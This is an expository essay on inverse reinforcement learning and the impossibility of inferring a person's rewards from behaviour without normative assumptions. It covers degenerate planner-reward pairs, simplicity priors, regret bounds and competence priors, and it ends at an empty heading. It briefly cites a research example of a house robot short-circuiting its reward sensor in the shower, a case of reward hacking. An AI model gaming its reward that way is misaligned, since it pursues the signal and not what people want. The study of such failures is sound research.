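# Normative assumptions for inferring what people want from what they do

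## Rewards, planners and the behaviour they jointly produce

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced it, though economists were already estimating preferences from choices. Both fields face the same problem, which is that a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it. A chess player who gives away her queen may want to lose, perhaps to let a child win, or she may have missed the threat, and the move would look the same either way.

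To infer what a player wants from her moves, we have to assume something about how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such assumptions normative. These assumptions include a view of which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and we can't get that view from watching her play.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

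Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. A programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and the machine finds the behaviour that collects the most reward by trial and error. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward function for driving is hard to write because the programmer has to specify how the various considerations trade off, such as exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Abbeel and Ng (2004) set out to avoid this difficulty in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

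One way to avoid the problem is to copy an expert without inferring a reward. In imitation learning, a machine learns to copy what a driver did in each recorded situation. But it copies her mistakes along with her skill, and it has little information about what to do in situations she never faced. Ng and Russell held that the reward, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

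An example from economics shows how a transferable reward can answer a question that a copy of existing behaviour cannot. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales cannot show what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

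The methods also work at scale. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong reward does little harm in imitation learning as long as it helps the machine imitate well. But if the aim is to find out what a person actually prefers, perhaps to help her get it, the inferred reward has to match her real one as closely as possible. Assumptions about her rationality matter most for this second use.

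### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the description of the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A reward function R completes the process, often with a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann start from the process without its reward, since the observer is trying to infer the reward.

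A policy, written π, is the full rule of the person's behaviour. It covers every state, including states she may never reach.

The planner, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The reward function, R, represents everything the person wants, while p represents her skill, haste, forgetfulness and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is then a joint hypothesis about how she decides and what she wants. The pair is compatible with her policy, π, if p(R) = π.

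Skalse and Abate call a function from rewards to policies a behavioural model, and most IRL algorithms take one as given. The algorithm assumes the planner p, observes the policy π and solves for the reward R. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) say in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this is still the typical assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann treat p as unknown too. This makes the problem much harder, but it is the right way to pose it for human beings, because we have no complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour. As Skalse and Abate observe, such an account would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science.

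### One evening, three explanations

Suppose a woman can sign up at noon for an exercise class that evening. If she signs up, she can still choose in the evening between the class and television. If she doesn't, she watches television. An observer learns that she always signs up and then watches television, and tries to infer what she wants.

On one account, exercise costs her 6 tonight and brings her 8 tomorrow, television is worth 0, and signing up is worth nothing in itself. Her planner is present-biased: it halves the value of everything that lies in the future. At noon both the effort and the benefit are still to come, so the class looks worth

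0.5 × (-6 + 8) = +1,

and she signs up. By evening the effort is immediate and only the benefit gets halved:

-6 + 0.5 × 8 = -2.

Television at 0 now beats the class, so she stays in. The account must also assume that at noon she expects to follow through. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, call such a planner naive. They contrast it with a sophisticated planner, who foresees her own change of mind. A sophisticated version of this woman would know at noon that she would end up watching television, and would have no reason to sign up.

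The reversal doesn't depend on halving the future, which is a crude form of bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) and fits human choices fairly well. Buying a gym membership has a reward of -1, exercising has a reward of -16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. Before the agent buys the membership, the whole plan is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. After the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so going home is better.

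The woman's behaviour can also be explained without any bias. In this second account, she gets a reward of 1 from signing up, perhaps because she likes to think of herself as someone who exercises. Television is worth 0 and exercise is worth -2. Her planner is fully rational, so she picks the plan with the highest total reward. Signing up and watching television gives 1, signing up and exercising gives 1 - 2 = -1, and not signing up gives 0. She therefore signs up and watches television, as in the first account.

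The third account is perverse but fits just as well. In it, the rewards have the opposite signs from those in the second, so signing up is worth -1 and exercise +2, and she has an anti-rational planner, which picks the plan with the lowest total. The three plans, in the same order, total -1, +1 and 0, so she again signs up and stays in. The same reversal works for any pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by -p(R) = p(-R), so (-p)(-R) = p(R), which means that reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged.

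Nobody would take the third account seriously as a description of a person, but it fits her behaviour, so rejecting it requires some other reason.

### What an assistant should do

The difference matters when someone acts on the answer. An assistant, human or machine, might try to get the woman as much of her own reward as possible. It can leave her alone, get her to the class she booked, or cancel the booking and drive her to a drop-in class. The totals below count tomorrow's benefit in full because, on the first account, the halving is part of the planner, not of what she wants.

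| What happens | Present-biased account | Rational account | Anti-rational account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs up, watches television | 0 | +1 | -1 |
| Signs up, goes to the class | +2 | -1 | +1 |
| Does not sign up, watches television | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not sign up, goes to a drop-in class | +2 | -2 | +2 |

If she is present-biased, the assistant should hold her to her booking. If she is rational, it should leave her on the sofa, because she already has the best available outcome. If she is anti-rational, it should cancel the booking, which she dislikes, and take her to the drop-in class. An assistant that copied her would sign her up and switch on the television, which is the best thing it could do if she is rational and the worst if she is anti-rational.

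Mistakes here have a measurable cost. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy for the same reward function. If the assistant drags her to the class she booked and the rational account is the true one, she ends up with -1 where she could have had +1, a regret of 2. (This technical quantity has nothing to do with the feeling of regret, though the feeling will matter later as a source of evidence.)

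Watching her for longer, in more varied situations, would help the observer a little. Suppose the class starts to take a deposit worth 3, which she loses if she doesn't turn up. The present-biased woman still signs up at noon, and in the evening she goes, because going (-2) is better than losing the deposit (-3). The rational woman no longer signs up, because she would end up below 0 whether or not she went. Observing her in this situation would therefore distinguish these two accounts. But the anti-rational account, with the value of the deposit also reversed, matches the rational one here and in every other possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reward remains undetermined even when the observer knows the policy perfectly from the outset and so has nothing left to learn from watching.

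### Ambiguities that do less harm

Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless. Doubling all the numbers in the present-biased account, so that exercise gives a reward of -12 and then 16, changes neither the woman's choices nor the assistant's ranking of the outcomes. Adding 5 to the reward at noon, in the evening and on the next day is also harmless, because it raises every plan's total by 15. Researchers can therefore pick a convenient scale. Armstrong and Mindermann keep rewards between -1 and 1 (dividing the woman's original rewards by 8 would do this), and Kim and colleagues make all the rewards in a problem add up to one. Potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps, also leaves the best policy unchanged.

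Another ambiguity lies in between. Even if the observer knows that a person is perfectly rational, many rewards can make the same policy optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If the woman is rational, her distaste for exercise could be 2 or 200, and she would stay in either way. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, such ambiguity causes no problem while the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but the reward may not be safe to use in a new one. Observing a rational agent across enough environments can remove the ambiguity.

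Multiplying a reward by -1 turns the best outcome into the worst. If the planner changes sign too, behaviour stays the same in every environment, so observing it can't reveal the change.

### What a normative assumption does

A normative assumption is anything that ranks compatible pairs against each other although no observation of behaviour can. The effect is easiest to see in terms of probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The same can be done over planner-reward pairs. For two pairs A and B and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives

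P(A | o) / P(B | o) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(o | A) / P(o | B)].

If both pairs are compatible with the woman's policy, they give each of her actions the same probability. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the odds between A and B don't change. An observer who starts by giving each of the three accounts of her evening a probability of one third will still do so after watching a thousand evenings.

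A normative assumption can enter this calculation as an extra update. After the ordinary update, the observer multiplies each pair's probability by a weight and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the observer assumes that plans people make in advance are a better guide to their wishes than what they do when tired, and that hardly anyone pursues the opposite of what they want. With illustrative weights of 6 for the present-biased account, 3 for the rational one and 1 for the anti-rational one, the probabilities move from a third each to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This change comes from the assumptions, not from her behaviour, which all three accounts had predicted.

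The other form is an adjusted prior. The observer starts at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, applies only the ordinary update, and reaches the same result. The two forms are equivalent because a pair fixes what she would do in every situation, so the observer can work out how much extra weight to give it before seeing her do anything. The choice between them is a matter of convenience. A rule such as "believe her when she says she is disappointed" is easy to apply to each remark as it comes up but might be impractical to write as a prior over all pairs, while a general preference for competent planners is simpler to state at the start.

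People have proposed many normative assumptions for inferring rewards from behaviour. Some use a prior that favours planners that are good at achieving their goals. Most work in IRL assumes that people are rational, or rational apart from random noise, while Kim and colleagues assume a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal. Others build a known bias into the planner, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do with time-inconsistency, or estimate the bias's strength from behaviour, as in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). Another approach tries to find the reward in the internal workings of the program or brain that produced the behaviour. Another is to trust what people say about their own choices, including their expressions of regret. Philosophers and economists also have principles for choosing among interpretations of a person,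 several of which are much older than machine learning.

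## Why neither observation nor simplicity picks out the reward

Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, considers whether a machine with enough data could learn a person's biases and her reward at the same time. He sums up the answer as "Not without more assumptions". An observer might still hope to avoid normative assumptions by picking the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do.

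Simplicity is harder to rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. They also proved that a sensible explanation is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite. They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and most of the later dispute concerns this claim.

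### Every reward fits every policy

By Theorem 1 in their paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Someone could claim that the woman who signs up for an exercise class and then watches television wants only to run marathons. The claim fits her behaviour perfectly if that reward is paired with a planner that signs up and watches television whatever the reward is. Nobody plans like that, but the definition allows it, because a planner is only a function from rewards to policies and its output doesn't have to change when the reward does.

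Observation narrows down the planner slightly more than the reward. It can exclude a planner that wouldn't produce her policy under any reward, such as one that never signs up for anything. Any other planner remains possible, because some reward would make it produce her policy. Observation can never exclude a fully rational planner, because some reward makes whatever she did the best thing to do.

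The same gap appears in the probabilities. To work out how likely her policy is under a given reward, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

Given the reward from the present-biased account of her evening, the probability that she signs up and then stays in is 0 if the observer is certain that she is rational, and 1 if the observer is certain that she has the naive, present-biased planner. The observer has to choose P(p), the prior over planners, because it can't be inferred from her behaviour.

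A longer record doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the person's whole policy. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a related result about a single decision. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record of a person's past, but she prefers action A in one and action B in the other. A method that uses only the record must pick A with the same probability q in both worlds. It picks B with probability at most 1 - q, so in at least one world it is wrong with probability at least 1/2. The argument still holds with more records from the same source.

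That result covers only cases where the records are identical, so it doesn't rule out learning someone's preferences in general. Asking her a question might distinguish the two worlds if she would answer it differently in each. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, though, her policy already includes her answers to every question, and the observer still needs an assumption about how those answers relate to her wishes.

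### How badly an assistant can do

If the reward could be anything, an assistant that tries to maximise it could do a lot of harm. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this bound to inferring rewards from behaviour.

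In the smallest example, the assistant chooses once between two actions, left and right. One gives a reward of +1 and the other -1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. The worst outcome is to get -1 when +1 was available, a regret of 2. An assistant that always picks the same action risks this. If it tosses a fair coin instead, its average reward is 0 whichever action is good, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum. A biased coin has a worse worst case. If the assistant goes left with probability q, its expected regret is 2 - 2q when left is good and 2q when right is good, and one of these is greater than 1 unless q is 1/2.

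(Armstrong and Mindermann consider only policies without randomness, so in their setting a coin toss isn't available and the assistant risks the full 2. Everitt and colleagues allow random policies.)

The general proof works the same way. Suppose a policy earns V on average under the reward R, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. Its regret is M - V. Under the reversed reward -R, it earns -V and the best possible total is -m, so its regret is V - m. The two regrets add up to M - m, which is the largest regret any policy could have under R, so at least one of them is half of M - m or more. Choosing R to make M - m as large as possible gives the bound.

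In the example of the woman's evening, leaving her alone has a regret of 0 on the rational account and 3 on the anti-rational one. Getting her to the class she booked has regrets of 2 and 1, keeping her at home without a booking has 1 and 2, and taking her to a drop-in class has 3 and 0. Each pair again adds up to 3, so no plan can guarantee a regret below 1.5.

Everitt and colleagues studied a slightly different problem, in which a machine observes a reward that may be false. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and that the rewards for its other activities, such as baking cakes, are false. Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every possible error removes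 any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Allowing every possible planner likewise removes any connection between behaviour and reward.

One of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it in 2018, stressed this similarity. An earlier version, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), had included their own proof of the bound. The reviewer thought their proof added little to the existing theorem and advised them to emphasize simplicity more, since their result there was new. The published version credits the bound to Everitt's group.

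Another reviewer objected on practical grounds that researchers already knew IRL doesn't guarantee the true reward, and that their methods still perform well enough. This is a fair point about imitation, but it is less reassuring when an assistant uses the inferred reward to decide how to change what the person does. The bound concerns only the worst case, however, and an observer with good reason to think the anti-rational account very unlikely needn't give that case much weight. Simplicity might seem to provide such a reason.

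### What counts as simple

Similar problems arise throughout science. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. "No free lunch" theorems show that no method works without assumptions, and researchers often escape them by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. This assumption has the advantage of applying to hypotheses in general, so the observer wouldn't need any views about human beings.

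Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million 9s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly need a program about as long as the efficiently coded list. A simplicity prior based on this measure roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of program, so a hypothesis whose program is 10 bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight.

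No program can calculate this measure for every object. The blog post *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard argument. If such a program existed, we could write a slightly longer one that searches for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and prints it. This new program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but no program that short can print that string. So we have no general way to measure the complexity of a person's policy. We can still compare the lengths of programs that we build out of one another, which is enough for the proofs.

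The measure also depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other, but the choice of languages can make that constant as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of a person has the one-character code "0" and every other explanation has an enormously long code. Any proof about simplicity has to exclude languages rigged in this way.

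### Three degenerate pairs

The intended pair is the planner-reward pair that people would judge to be a reasonable account of someone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it with three degenerate pairs, which can be built mechanically from the policy.

The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which returns the person's policy whatever the reward. The greedy pair uses a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The double-negative pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair, so following the policy gives a reward of -1 and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

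All three fit the woman's behaviour exactly, but an assistant that used them would do very different things.

| Pair | Reward for each thing she does | Reward for anything else | What the assistant would try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular, since all outcomes are equal |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Keep her doing exactly what she does already |
| Double-negative | -1 | 0 | Get her to do anything else |

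The greedy pair formalizes the familiar opinion that people always do what they really want. Its reward makes her policy the best possible in the long run as well as at each step, so a fully rational planner would fit just as well as a greedy one. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong said that in this picture of human life, every decision we make is the best we could have made.

### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

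We can turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs in a few steps that are short in most programming languages. We first apply the planner to the reward, which gives the policy. We can then turn the policy into an indifferent planner and attach a zero reward, or turn it into a reward function and attach the greedy planner. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the greedy pair gives the double-negative pair. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

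Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions never add more than c bits to the shortest program for a pair. They include a fourth conversion, which reverses the signs of the planner and the reward in whatever pair we start with. If F is any of the four conversions and K is Kolmogorov complexity in the language, the condition is

K(F(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The trick language fails this test unless c is enormous, because reversing the signs of the pair with code "0" would produce one of the enormously long programs. The paper gives no value of c for any real language. It calls a language reasonable if c seems intuitively small, and notes that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

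By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair in a c-reasonable language. The proof converts the simplest pair, whatever it is, into each degenerate pair, adding at most c bits. Suppose the simplest pair's shortest program has a million bits and c is 100. Then the indifferent pair's shortest program has at most 1,000,100 bits. It also has at least a million, because no compatible pair has a shorter program than the simplest one. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and double-negative pairs.

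Proposition 8 concerns the intended pair and its mirror image, (-p, -R), which is also compatible. Reversing the signs is one of the four conversions, so the mirror image is at most c bits more complex than the intended pair. Reversing them again returns the intended pair, so the same bound holds in the other direction, and the two complexities differ by at most c bits.

The proofs are sound, but "within c bits" is weaker than it may sound. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a difference of 100 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^30. Proposition 7 doesn't rule out that the intended pair is the simplest by that margin, in which case the observer could all but ignore the degenerate pairs.

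The NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the regret bound had a similar concern about the draft's constant. It had to satisfy several conditions at once and might be large, so the reviewer asked for an upper limit. The published definition of a c-reasonable language is tidier but doesn't set one.

A small difference in length would be a poor reason to prefer one sign to the other. Suppose the intended pair is 3 bits shorter than its mirror image because the programming language has a built-in command for finding a maximum and needs a minus sign to find a minimum. A strict simplicity prior would favour the intended pair by 8 to 1. In a language with a built-in command for finding a minimum instead, the mirror image might be shorter. The woman would be the same in both cases, so an observer who relied on those 3 bits would be basing a conclusion about what she wants on the design of a programming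 language.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair looks slow. The planner checks the reward of every available action before choosing one, and each check runs the whole policy again. With 50 actions, it would run the policy 50 times per decision. Perhaps a measure that counted running time would penalise the degenerate pairs.

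In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the programs and one that adds its logarithm. Neither rules out the indifferent pair, because its planner never uses the reward and takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair also remains if its planner receives the program that computes the reward and can read its code. The planner can check whether the program has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and takes that action; otherwise it compares the rewards as before. This shortcut makes the greedy pair almost as fast as the policy without changing the planner's choices, and it works for the double-negative pair too.

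This result is Proposition 10, and its proof is only a sketch. For the greedy and double-negative pairs, the proof also depends on letting planners read code, which the original definition of a planner doesn't allow.

Limiting the complexity of only one component fails more quickly. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and the other two have very simple planners. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex, which would exclude all three pairs. But an observer could then combine them, treating the woman as indifferent at noon and greedy in the evening. These hybrids can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion, and Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the intended pair to be simpler.

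### Is the intended pair more complex?

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open how complex the intended pair is. Conjecture 9 is that its complexity isn't close to the minimum. If that is right, a simplicity prior would push the observer away from the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with arguments they call mostly qualitative. They couldn't easily make the arguments more rigorous, since a precise definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the whole problem.

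Their main argument is that the intended pair contains a lot of information about bias. Given both a planner and a reward, we can calculate how far the person falls short of her best possible result in every situation. In the present-biased account, the woman loses 2 by staying in after signing up, and loses nothing when a deposit makes her go. A full account of a real person would have to get such numbers right for all her biases in every situation she could face.

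One of their examples is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because the shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and 1 at every step for the double-negative pair.

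But the policy is very complex too, and perhaps all this information about bias is already in it. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, which *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* also sets out, makes the question precise. Up to a small correction,

K(policy, biases) = K(policy) + K(biases | policy),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that works out the biases when it has the policy as an input. The intended pair determines both the policy and the biases, so it must be at least roughly as complex as the two together. If there is a short recipe for reading the biases off the policy, the last term is small and the argument fails. If there isn't, the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones.

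Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons to think there is no short recipe. First, people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves, which suggests that any particular answer depends partly on who is judging. Second, philosophers and economists have long looked for such a recipe without finding one.

The version that the NeurIPS reviewers read had a theorem in place of the conjecture. The theorem assumed that the policy and the biases together are more complex than the policy alone by more than 5C, where C is the constant that the reviewer wanted limited. The reviewer objected that this strong assumption was unjustified and that the 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. The authors' response persuaded the reviewer that the assumption was plausible, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. "Conjecture" is still the more accurate name, because the theorem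 assumed most of what it was meant to prove.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the results about degenerate pairs but disputed the arguments for Conjecture 9. He proposed that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, and called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis.

If this is true, the shortest program for the woman's policy represents what she wants and how she plans, and combines the two. We would build the greedy pair by wrapping that program as a reward function, so the greedy pair would be slightly longer than the intended one. It would still be within c bits of the minimum, as Proposition 7 requires, but a search that started with the shortest programs would reach the intended pair first.

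Kokotajlo then argued that none of the evidence for Conjecture 9 is strong evidence against this hypothesis. The intended pair is complex, but so is the behaviour of a human brain, and only the difference in complexity matters. The intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does any particular way of generating the policy. The long search for a recipe shows only that the problem is hard for people, who have never been able to search all possible programs in order of length.

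He also thought that the argument proved too much, because it would apply equally well to physics. Physicists also explain events with a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe. We can build degenerate pairs here too: the initial conditions could be a void, with a law that lists everything that will ever happen, or they could be the complete list of events, with laws that do nothing. Both are almost as simple as the simplest pair, for the same reason as in Proposition 7. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity can't help physicists find the laws.

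### Armstrong's answers

Much of Stuart Armstrong's reply in the discussion that followed was about the information on bias. He compared the pairs to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture that stands for the policy. Another unpacks into the same picture and a second, complicated one that stands for the biases. The file that contains both pictures has to be larger, unless the picture of the biases is easy to work out from the picture of the policy.

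Kokotajlo answered that this begged the question, since on his hypothesis the intended pair is no longer than the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong agreed that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but he said that somebody would have to show it, and that nobody having found one is evidence against it. By this point they were disagreeing about the size of K(biases | policy), which neither had a way to calculate.

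Armstrong had a separate argument that doesn't depend on this quantity. By Proposition 8, even if the intended pair were the simplest, its mirror image would be about as simple. Kokotajlo replied that anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a theory in physics, and nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless there. The parallel holds for complexity, and in both cases the predictions stay the same. But a physicist loses nothing by adopting the extra minus signs, whereas an assistant that adopts the mirror image of the woman's reward works against her.

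This is close to Armstrong's own reason for rejecting the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody has run, which corresponds to finding the policy. With unlimited data and computing power, they could do so completely. An observer who had found the woman's policy would know everything she would ever do, but would still have to divide it into what she wants and how she plans. A later post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, makes the same distinction between attributing preferences to people to predict them better and doing so to find out what we should satisfy. Kokotajlo maintained that physicists also want the division into laws and initial conditions so that they can answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

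Armstrong said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, so they didn't worry him much. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would fit both the behaviour and those two bits. Excluding all of them would take so much more information that the observer would more or less have written out the intended pair by hand.

Kokotajlo argued correctly that Armstrong and Mindermann hadn't ruled out the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, though he didn't believe it himself. He expected the simplest program for a person's behaviour to have many components, with no obvious line between planner and reward. People would then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve and which it should improve on. Another participant thought the hypothesis very unlikely for a different reason. If a large number N of planner-reward pairs are about as simple as the intended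 one, the intended pair has only about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest, unless there is some special connection between being simple and being right.

Kokotajlo thought there might be such a connection in one kind of case. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We could explain this by a real concern for the poor together with a list of special excuses, or by a wish to look as if he cares. The second explanation is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason. But both explanations already treat him as a fairly normal person. They leave out the greedy pair, on which he wants to do each thing he does.

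### Why further experiments don't settle it

Armstrong later restated his argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so the rest has to come from assumptions. Behaviour also contains a lot of information, as one commenter objected, but every pair of biases and preferences compatible with the behaviour has to reproduce all of it, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

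*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a later example, in which a woman bids for chocolate in an auction where honest bids are best. With made-up prices, she bids 6 for milk chocolate and 4 for dark, and she bids a little more if the auctioneer has just mentioned a high number and a little less after a low one. Perhaps she prefers milk chocolate. Or perhaps she prefers dark, but the auctioneer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour", which biases her bid for milk up by 2 and her bid for dark down by 2. Or perhaps she prefers dark, but actually enjoys chocolate more when it has a nicer description. The effect of the numbers could be an anchoring bias, or she could like naming numbers close to ones she has just heard. The three explanations of her prices and two of the effect of the numbers make six combinations, all of which fit the same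 behaviour.

Another experiment may not settle whether she has an anchoring bias or likes naming nearby numbers. Suppose we let her choose which number the auctioneer mentions. If she likes naming nearby numbers, she should choose a low one, to enjoy herself and pay less. If she has an anchoring bias and knows it, she might choose the amount she was going to bid anyway, to cancel the effect. But even if she chooses that amount, an observer who thinks she is rational can add another reward, for choosing numbers that match her own valuation when someone asks her to.

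Most of us would find that contrived. Armstrong argues that this is because we already assume that people want money, treat one pound as being as good as another and are fairly good at getting what they want. Without those assumptions, the extra reward might not look contrived. Thor can seem a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations because we can easily imagine an angry person and forget how much it would take to specify one. Similarly, dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes feels simple because we can read other people. Armstrong also claims that full rationality will remain a simpler explanation than the true one however many experiments we run, but this claim depends on Conjecture 9.

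Simplicity becomes more useful once the observer has made some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if she assumes, for example, that embarrassment is evidence of failing to get what one wants, it is simpler to suppose that most embarrassment means this than to make a separate rule for each case. How much she would need to assume is uncertain. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) includes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples would be nearly enough. For a machine that already understood human concepts, *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes an even shorter suggestion, which is to tell it to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the answer was no, though it might come much closer than other approaches.

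## Priors that favour competent planners

An observer needs a prior over planners to work out how likely a person's behaviour is under a given reward. Most people are fairly good at getting what they want, so one obvious choice is to give competent planners more weight.

### Scoring a planner by its average reward

A commenter on Armstrong's *Reward learning summary* proposed a prior that favours competent planners. To score a planner, we draw many reward functions at random, let the planner choose a policy for each, and average the rewards those policies earn. A planner's prior probability rises with its score, for example in proportion to exp(k × score), where k sets how strongly we favour competence. The commenter called this an evolutionary prior, because planners that usually do well are more likely to exist, and thought it would remove the no-free-lunch result.

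An agent makes a single choice between left and right. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the rewarded one. Only four deterministic planners are possible.

| Planner | Choice if left is rewarded | Choice if right is rewarded | Score | Prior with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Left | Right | 1 | 0.776 |
| Indifferent, always left | Left | Left | 1/2 | 0.105 |
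| Indifferent, always right | Right | Right | 1/2 | 0.105 |
| Anti-rational | Right | Left | 0 | 0.014 |

Suppose the person goes left. If she wants left, the rational planner and the "always left" planner both predict this, so the probability that she goes left is 0.776 + 0.105 = 0.881. If she wants right, only the "always left" and anti-rational planners predict it, so the probability is 0.119. An observer who started with even odds is now 88% sure that she wanted left. With k = 0, all four planners are equally likely, so both probabilities are 1/2 and the observer learns nothing.

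The prior also breaks the tie between a pair and its double negative. "She wants left and is rational" and "she wants right and is anti-rational" fit equally well and are about equally simple, but the prior favours the rational pair by e⁴, or about 55 to 1. This works in general if R and -R are equally likely to be drawn. The planner -p does for R what p does for -R, so it loses on average exactly what p gains:

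score(-p) = -score(p).

The scores are symmetrical around 0, so any planner that scores better than an indifferent one has a mirror image that scores worse. (In the table, the scores are symmetrical around 1/2 because the rewards there run from 0 to 1.)

### The trouble with many possible rewards

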